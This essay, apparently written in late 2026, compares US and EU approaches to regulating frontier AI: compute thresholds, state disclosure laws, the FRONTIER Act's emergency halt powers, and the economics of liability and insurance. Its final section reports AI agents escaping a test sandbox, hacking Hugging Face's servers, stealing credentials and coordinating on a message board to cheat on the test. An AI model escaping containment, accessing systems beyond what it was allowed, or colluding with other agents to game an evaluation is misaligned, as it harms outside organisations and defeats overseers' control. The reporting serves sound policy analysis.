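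California had meanwhile tried to go further with Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024. Its threshold was also 10²⁶ operations. Critics said that falling computing prices would bring ordinary models over this threshold, so an amendment limited the bill to models that cost at least $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If they failed and such harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

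A year later Newsom signed a milder bill from Wiener, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Any developer above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

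New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed its own bill, SB 315, shortly before June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A federal bill would displace parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of that bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the three as closely related statutes on frontier safety.

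The move away from licensing since 2023 is partly political. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing that year, and that the federal government has since opposed the states' own efforts because it worries about overregulation. California and New York settled on laws that require developers to disclose information, but neither law lets an official order an emergency halt to a model.

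### How the European system works

Beyond disclosure, the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this class. Developers must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines it runs on.

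A presumption is an assumption that evidence can overturn, so the Commission can accept or reject a developer's argument that its model is an exception. A developer whose model stays on the list can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new and detailed reasons.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of business users. This allows the EU to cover models that a compute threshold alone would miss. A developer must also notify the Commission of a model below the threshold if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. No presumption applies to these models, so the developer has to recognise that its model qualifies.

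Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and to test a model itself or through experts it appoints. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or order a recall. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission can act on a weakness without showing that a catastrophe is imminent. However, its power to restrict or withdraw applies to models on the European market, so it has no obvious way to halt a training run or a model that a company uses only internally.

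### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan of this kind is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill sorts developers into three tiers and combines a compute threshold with an entity-based rule, much like the compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

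The lowest tier covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report on each new model they deploy and report critical safety incidents. The next tier covers large developers, which also have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. They must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they have followed it. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Developers in this tier must also hire an independent verification organisation, which judges whether the framework is good enough.

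The three-year period makes the spending test broader than Ball and Ramakrishnan's. A company that spent $400 million a year would spend $1.2 billion over the period and could count as large, although it would never pass their threshold of $1 billion in one year. The revenue test narrows the bill, because a laboratory that spent billions but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. That could exempt a company that builds a very powerful model and keeps it for its own use.

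The bill would let the Commerce Department raise these thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. This is a limitation because Heim and Koessler give reasons for revising thresholds in either direction. If efficient training made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

One clause resembles a licence because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. But the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials need not judge whether a model is safe. The bill does require licences for the verification organisations, which must show that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate.

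The Secretary of Commerce can stop a model, whatever its developer's tier, but must first find an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

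If a verifier decides on a Monday that a model in use inside a company poses such a danger, it must tell the Secretary by Thursday. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem if there is time. The order might stop all work on the model or only part of it, for example by cutting off its access to the internet. It takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and normally also covers fine-tuned versions of the model.

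According to Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The company can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Violations cost up to $10 million a day. The bill would also limit the government's power, because it makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

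The bill's future is uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a full House vote was possible in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

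It would also change how the bill treats the states. The July version would stop them from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers where catastrophic risk is concerned. Trahan's would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which may help her, but any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

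### Who could halt a model

Several other proposals would give the government a similar power but divide it differently. Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, in The Straits Times, reports that the bill would let the government block the release or use of a model that posed an imminent risk, but only if a judge approved. The bill uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and accept independent evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

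In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

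The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Without that ability, a developer could not reliably carry out an order to stop a model. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Lieu, a Democrat, says the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down rogue models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*).

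The newest plan is the SAFE AI Act. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The plan combines safety frameworks and incident reports with civil penalties and an emergency power for "serious and immediate" danger. States could adopt stronger rules.

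| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Power to stop a model | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Report training, security and test results | None | – | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety plan; reasonable care | No emergency order | Damages for critical harm | Vetoed September 2024 |
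| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; incident reports | No emergency order | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; incident reports | No emergency order | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | In force from 1 January 2027 |
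| EU AI Act | Capabilities at the frontier, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; or designation | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and spending | Reports, audits, independent verification | Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order | In committee; Trahan rewriting it |
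| Anthropic's draft | The most powerful models | Testing, publication, independent evaluation | Government, with a judge's approval first | – | Circulating among lawmakers |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Safety framework; incident reports | Emergency power | Civil penalties | Outline published |
| Senate draft | The most advanced capabilities | Duty of care | Government can block release; court challenge | – | No text by mid-September |
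| AI Kill Switch Act | The most advanced systems | Keep the ability to shut a model down | Homeland Security | – | Introduced July 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act would allow the earliest intervention, because the Secretary could halt a model's development and internal use as well as its release. Accounts of the Senate draft mention only release. The proposals also differ in the evidence an official needs. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both require an imminent danger of a defined size, while the Senate draft reportedly refers more loosely to models judged unsafe.

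The sharpest difference is over when a judge becomes involved. Requiring a judge's approval first makes it harder for an official to suspend a model for political or commercial reasons. This is a practical concern for Anthropic, which the government forced to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Prior approval also causes some delay while the judge, who may know little about AI, considers technical evidence. The delay can be short, because American courts can issue urgent orders within hours. Review afterwards lets the government act faster but protects a developer less, since a 45-day order may do most of its commercial damage before a court rules.

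### Whether the government would find out in time

The main objection to this approach is that an emergency power is useless if the government learns of the danger too late. A developer that needs a licence has to bring its evidence to the regulator before it can proceed. Without a licence requirement, the regulator has to learn of the danger some other way.

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's parameters, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, so the duty applies long before release. Large developers must also send the government a summary of the risks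 from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

These reports would help, but they have gaps. An incident report concerns something that has already happened, and a copy of stolen parameters could be anywhere after 72 hours. Summaries come only every three months, so a developer could start and finish a 70-day training run between two of them. The developer also writes both documents, so they contain only what its staff have noticed and chosen to include. The bill does prohibit false statements in the public report on a new model, and breaches of the reporting duties carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

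The independent verifiers are the stronger safeguard. They would have continuing access to a company's records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. The government would receive each report at the same time as the company, so the company could not soften it first. A verifier that found an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have to say so within seven days. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

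However, only the largest developers would need a verifier, and they would not need one soon. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies could then wait up to a year after the first suitable organisation received a licence. Even if the department met its deadline and licensed one immediately, the duty might not apply until about 18 months after the bill became law.

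It is also doubtful that enough good verifiers will exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that there is no private market for this work yet and that the government must do the checking itself at first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a federal blueprint from OpenAI, warns that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is especially difficult. They could lose their licences if models they had approved proved inadequately protected, but victims of a disaster could sue them only for wilful misconduct. Poor methods would weaken licensing too, since it also needs reliable tests. But when the evidence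 is unclear, a regulator can withhold a licence, while the Secretary of Commerce would have trouble showing that a catastrophe was imminent.

Even with early warning, the government might learn of a serious weakness and lack the power to act. Suppose a verifier reports that a company's protection against theft is poor, but there is no sign of an imminent attack. The company must describe how it will respond, and the verifier must give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The fines in this part of the bill punish a company for refusing access, missing a report or misleading the government, but not for leaving the weakness in place. Officials might address the problem indirectly, by setting minimum standards for safety frameworks and fining companies that break their own frameworks, but they could not issue an emergency order.

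Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to close this gap by letting the government push companies to fix known problems before a catastrophe is imminent. The European Commission can already order a developer to reduce a serious risk without taking the model off the market.

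## The case for regulating uses and harms instead

The same language model can summarise a hospital's patient notes, help a bank decide who gets a loan, and help a thief write a convincing email to the bank's customers. The model's developer often cannot tell the thief's request from an honest marketing department's. People who would regulate uses and harms think the law should deal with the hospital, the bank and the thief, and leave the model's training alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer an entity-based rule for frontier developers, accept part of this reasoning. They write that no model is safe in itself, because safety depends largely on the systems and processes around it.

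Existing agencies often know the settings where AI is used well. American insurance regulators, for example, are using their existing powers. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, about half the states have adopted a model bulletin on how insurers should govern their use of AI. In March 2026 twelve states began testing a standard supplement for examinations that covers how an insurer uses AI, which of its AI models are high-risk and what data those models use. A new AI agency would first have to learn about insurance, medicine, banking and aviation.

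The position has support in the Trump administration. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules.

### The argument against restricting models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are prominent critics of licensing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a powerful but familiar kind of technology. They consider this the most likely outcome but admit they could be wrong. They want policy to reduce this uncertainty, and they oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control, because these would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

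In the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they judge how extraordinary a rule is by asking whether it acts on predicted harm, whether it restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, and whether it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a rule has, the stronger the justification it needs, especially if a milder alternative exists. A requirement to get a licence before releasing a model has at least two of these features, because it acts on what the model might do and burdens the company and all its honest customers to stop a few criminals. It would bypass normal lawmaking only if a president imposed it by emergency order.

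Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions would achieve much. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons with treaties, inspections and sometimes force. This was possible partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI, since the main techniques are public and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a capability scarce for longer, a government would have to stop developers from publishing model parameters and control who can rent access to capable models. Each restriction would create pressure for another, so Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

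Supporters of compute thresholds would answer that advanced chips are the equivalent of uranium. Chips do constrain anyone who wants to be first to train the next frontier model, but they are much less of an obstacle to running a model that is already public.

Officials have misjudged new technologies before. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later executive action undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This is good evidence that officials can overlook a technology's benefits, though encryption is mainly defensive, unlike a model that is skilled at hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan also give an example that points the other way, in which Americans accepted wider government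 surveillance after terrorists took up dynamite.

### Resilience as the alternative

Kapoor and Narayanan want resilience instead, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital with good computer security is safer against every attacker, including one who uses a foreign or stolen model that no domestic licence could stop. Restricting models relies on a single barrier, which a cheaper way to train them could suddenly remove.

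Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars of damage, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and got better at distributing repairs. The defence did not consist of restricting access to computers. Some of the testing tools have long found flaws at a scale no human could match. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it fails. Attackers could download such tools free, but defenders had the advantage of fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses.

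Supporters of this approach make a similar argument about biological weapons. An attacker with good instructions still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master techniques that are hard to learn from a text. Governments can make each step harder by having suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to attempt the process and find gaps in the safeguards.

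The comparison with fuzzers is limited. A fuzzer finds flaws that a person must then exploit, whereas AI agents have recently broken into outside systems as a shortcut to finishing a task. Biological defences are also slower to repair than software, because a company can send out a patch within days but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

Resilience needs many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this. They think licensing looks attractive partly because it needs fewer people to act. They also accept that limiting access to a new model might help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They therefore disagree with moderate supporters of licensing largely about whether the government should be able to compel such a delay, and for how long.

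### When liability works better than regulation

Resilience reduces the damage from a dangerous model but gives its developer little reason to make the model safer. Those who would regulate harms rely on liability to provide that reason. A developer that must pay for the damage its model does has a reason to prevent it, and officials don't have to prescribe the method.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed when this works. In his later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), x stands for what a company spends on precautions, p(x) for the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h for the harm. Society's total expected cost is

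x + p(x)h.

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It therefore spends the amount on precautions that minimises the combined cost of precautions and harm. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. It therefore takes exactly that much care, which is the best amount if the court has set the standard correctly.

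Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm and establish who caused it. In a negligence case, it must also work out which precautions were worth taking and what the AI developer did, and both questions may depend on details of training that few outsiders understand. A negligence rule also doesn't limit how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. A developer that trained ten powerful models with proper care would pay nothing for accidents that such care could not prevent, so liability would give it no reason to train fewer.

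*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Developers' knowledge of their own models is mostly a reason to prefer liability to rules applied before release. A frontier developer knows far more than any official about its training data, test results and safeguards, so it is better placed to find the cheapest way to reduce a risk. The developer loses this advantage when the danger comes from a capability that it has not discovered either. Officials may even know more about some threats, such as a foreign government's plans to steal a model.

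A developer can usually pay for the harm a faulty chatbot causes, but a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns.

Harm may also not lead to a lawsuit. A victim of an AI-written fraud may never learn which model wrote it, and an open-weight model may have passed through several developers. Even when the source is known, liability may be unclear, as Eastland reports that few precedents settle who pays for harm by an AI agent or how careful its developer must be. Large, visible incidents do attract suits. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes two against OpenAI, one from a nonprofit and one from Florida's attorney general, who also sued the company's chief executive.

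Liability costs less to run than regulation when there are many companies and few accidents, because courts act only after harm, while a regulator has to supervise every company, careful or not. But with five to ten American developers at the frontier, supervision would be fairly cheap, while a lawsuit over an AI disaster, with thousands of victims and rival technical experts, would be expensive.

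Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. By the same reasoning, liability is poorly suited to an AI-assisted epidemic but well suited to an airline chatbot that misstates a discount, where the loss is small, the passenger knows whom to sue and the airline can pay.

### A precaution that does not pay

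If precautions costing $300 million would cut the chance of a $100 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%, society's expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, so the precautions are worth buying. But a developer with only $20 billion to lose would go bankrupt in the disaster and lose no more than that. To that developer, the precautions are worth only 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million, so it would skip them.

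In general, the developer saves

chance of a lawsuit × fall in the chance of harm × the harm or its own wealth, whichever is smaller.

It takes the precautions if this exceeds their cost. If a lawsuit were certain, the figures above imply that it would take them only if it had at least $60 billion to lose.

| Developer's wealth | Harm | Chance of a lawsuit | Cost of precautions | Society saves | Developer saves | Does the developer act? |
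|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 billion | 100% | $300 million | $500 million | $100 million | No |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 100% | $300 million | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 50% | $300 million | $500 million | $250 million | No |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 100% | $300 million | $50 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 100% | $10 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion | No |

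A developer worth $1 trillion takes the precautions if a lawsuit is certain, but even a developer that large skips them if victims would succeed in suing only half the time.

When the harm is larger than any company can pay, liability still encourages cheap precautions. A developer worth $1 trillion and facing a $10 trillion harm would spend $300 million on a precaution, but it would not spend $10 billion on one that would save society $50 billion. Delaying a very profitable model for several months could be one of these expensive precautions.

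Also, a market value of $1 trillion consists mostly of expected profits rather than cash, and the disaster itself might destroy those profits. Shareholders would lose heavily, so the threat could still make them careful, but the victims might recover only a fraction of what the company had been worth.

### Insurance and punitive damages

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of companies that cannot pay. If the law made the $20 billion developer insure for the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be about $1 billion without the precautions and $500 million with them, leaving aside the insurer's costs. The developer would then spend $300 million on precautions to save $500 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can check that the precautions are in place.

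Nobody sells insurance on that scale. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers up to $50 million, one two-thousandth of $100 billion, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Other insurers are moving away from the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year.

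A law that required $100 billion of cover today would therefore stop frontier development. A lower requirement might still be useful, because insurers often test a model before they agree to cover it. But it would also let insurers decide who may operate, much as a licensing office would, although an insurer, unlike a licensing office, loses money if it misjudges the risk.

Some people in the industry want a government backstop, which would make much larger insurance cover possible but leave taxpayers with the risk of the worst disasters. Developers would also lose the incentive to take precautions unless the government charged careless ones more.

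Punitive damages, which exceed the harm a victim suffered, can make up for cases where victims fail to win compensation. If victims succeed in suing only half the time, a court can restore the developer's incentive to prevent harm by doubling the award when they do. For the trillion-dollar developer, a 50% chance of paying $200 billion has the same expected cost as a certain $100 billion. But doubling the award does not further deter a developer that could not pay the first $100 billion.

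Courts could also punish carelessness after smaller accidents, while the developer can still pay. Suppose the $300 million precautions would also cut the chance of a minor accident from 10% to 5%. An extra award of $8 billion after each minor accident would make the precautions worth another $400 million to the $20 billion developer, closing the gap. But if the accident had done $100 million of damage, the award would be 80 times the harm. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, so Congress or the courts would have to change the law considerably. Judges would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that had not happened, much as a regulator would.

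### Current law on uses and harms

The EU has the most elaborate rules on uses. Its AI Act classes a system as high-risk if, for example, an employer uses it to select job applicants or a bank uses it to assess borrowers. The supplier must manage the system's risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use the system must monitor it and assign competent staff to oversee it. The supplier has to meet its duties before it sells the system, so rules about uses can prevent harm.

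Most of these duties were to begin in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The EU's duties on developers of the largest models are already in force.

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, but older law covers some cases. Dickinson Wright explains that American law generally treats software as the tool of whoever uses it, so a company cannot escape responsibility by blaming its agent. Courts have also begun to treat some AI systems as products. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes how a court let a product liability claim against Character.AI proceed over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a child's suicide.

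Hacking by an AI agent is harder to fit into existing law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law on hacking, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. If an agent breaks into a server because that is the quickest way to finish its task, the agent's owner may not have intended the break-in.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill to close this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply parts of the hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could go to court to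 stop them. The bill therefore applies a form of negligence standard, and a court would have to decide which safeguards were reasonable.

Representative Lori Trahan, who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, released a draft of her CLAIM Act six days later. It would clarify developers' liability for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A third party here is a person or company with no contract with the developer, such as a company whose servers an agent has damaged. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI safety laws, but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

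An earlier bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a business using an AI system could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and solvent. Claims would then go to the developer, but the business would remain exposed if the developer could not pay.

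Contracts can instead shift the cost to business customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose updated terms make these customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A small firm could then have to pay for a flaw it had no means of finding or fixing.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has written a model bill that would void contracts of this kind. The Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove a defect or carelessness. A developer that published a model's parameters would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by versions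 other people had modified. The bill would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it uses a compute threshold to decide who is liable after harm occurs. But it doesn't require insurance, at least according to the Institute's summary, so a developer that could not pay the damages would still have too little reason to be careful.

### How many firms each rule burdens

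Supporters of use rules often present them as less burdensome because they leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan think use rules can be much more burdensome, since far more companies use AI than build frontier models. A duty that cost ten developers $5 million each would total $50 million, while one that cost 100,000 employers $10,000 each would total $1 billion.

Their main example is Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, loans, healthcare and similar services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that it might have covered small steps towards a larger one. If a company advertises a job on social media, for instance, an algorithm affects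 who sees the advertisement, so the company might have needed both documents. It might also have needed them if it asked a language model to help write the job description. At least a dozen states have considered bills with the same basic framework.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such duties to discourage companies from using AI at all, or to leave decisions about its use to senior managers, even though employees would find better uses by experimenting. A narrower law would reduce the problem. It could cover only final decisions about hiring or lending, and exempt firms that use a chatbot only for drafting. But legislators would then have to predict which uses deserve attention, while people keep finding new uses for general-purpose models.

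Narrower drafting would not help with dangers that arise in training. If a model learns to deceive people, the companies that buy it will rarely be able to detect this, let alone correct it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it makes little sense to place the duty on users whom the model might defraud or blackmail. A rule on uses also would not cover harm that a model does before anyone outside its developer can use it.

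### What disclosure adds to a lawsuit

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), Shavell showed that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. Regulators lack perfect information, and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

Liability and disclosure laws fit together for AI partly because a victim who must prove carelessness needs documents that only the developer has. Disclosure laws make some of these documents public. A published safety framework states what the company promised to do, an auditor's report shows whether it did so, and earlier incident reports can prove that it knew of a danger. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, a case could depend on whether the developer had reason to know that its agent could hack, and test results would be the best evidence of that.

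If developers were liable only for dangers they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for others, just as they would under a rule triggered by dangerous capabilities. Insurance can add to this incentive. Sacks has suggested that an insurer might refuse to cover directors personally because of a safety problem that the company had reported internally. He meant this as a way to enforce safety commitments, but it could also discourage employees from reporting problems. A legal duty to test and report makes it harder for a company to remain unaware of dangers.

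The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules, but on 9 October even its AI task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. It did not say what would happen to those that didn't.

Regulation can also set the standard of care that a court applies. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes state proposals that would protect companies from some liability if they follow a recognised risk-management framework. This gives companies a clear target and saves judges from inventing one. But complete protection would remove any incentive to do more than the framework requires, even when a developer knows of a danger the framework misses. Treating compliance as evidence of care, but not as a full defence, would preserve that incentive.

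## Has harm come from models before their release?

In 2026, models made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of several companies and a government agency during the developers' internal tests. Rules on use and liability for harm may therefore not be enough, because models can do damage before customers have them. Much of the evidence comes from the developers, who largely chose what to investigate and publish.

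### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out of the sandbox and guessed that Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data, might hold material that would help them pass the test. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

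In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Greenblatt (2026), a researcher who helped investigate the incident, puts the number of agents at about 1,200. The agents worked in separate sandboxes but used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

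Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial product, but the agents in the test ran without its usual protections.

The trouble had started in May, when some agents reached the internet without permission during training runs and some used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, added protections and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that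 the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both earlier alerts fall outside that week.

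### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests, had left a connection open.

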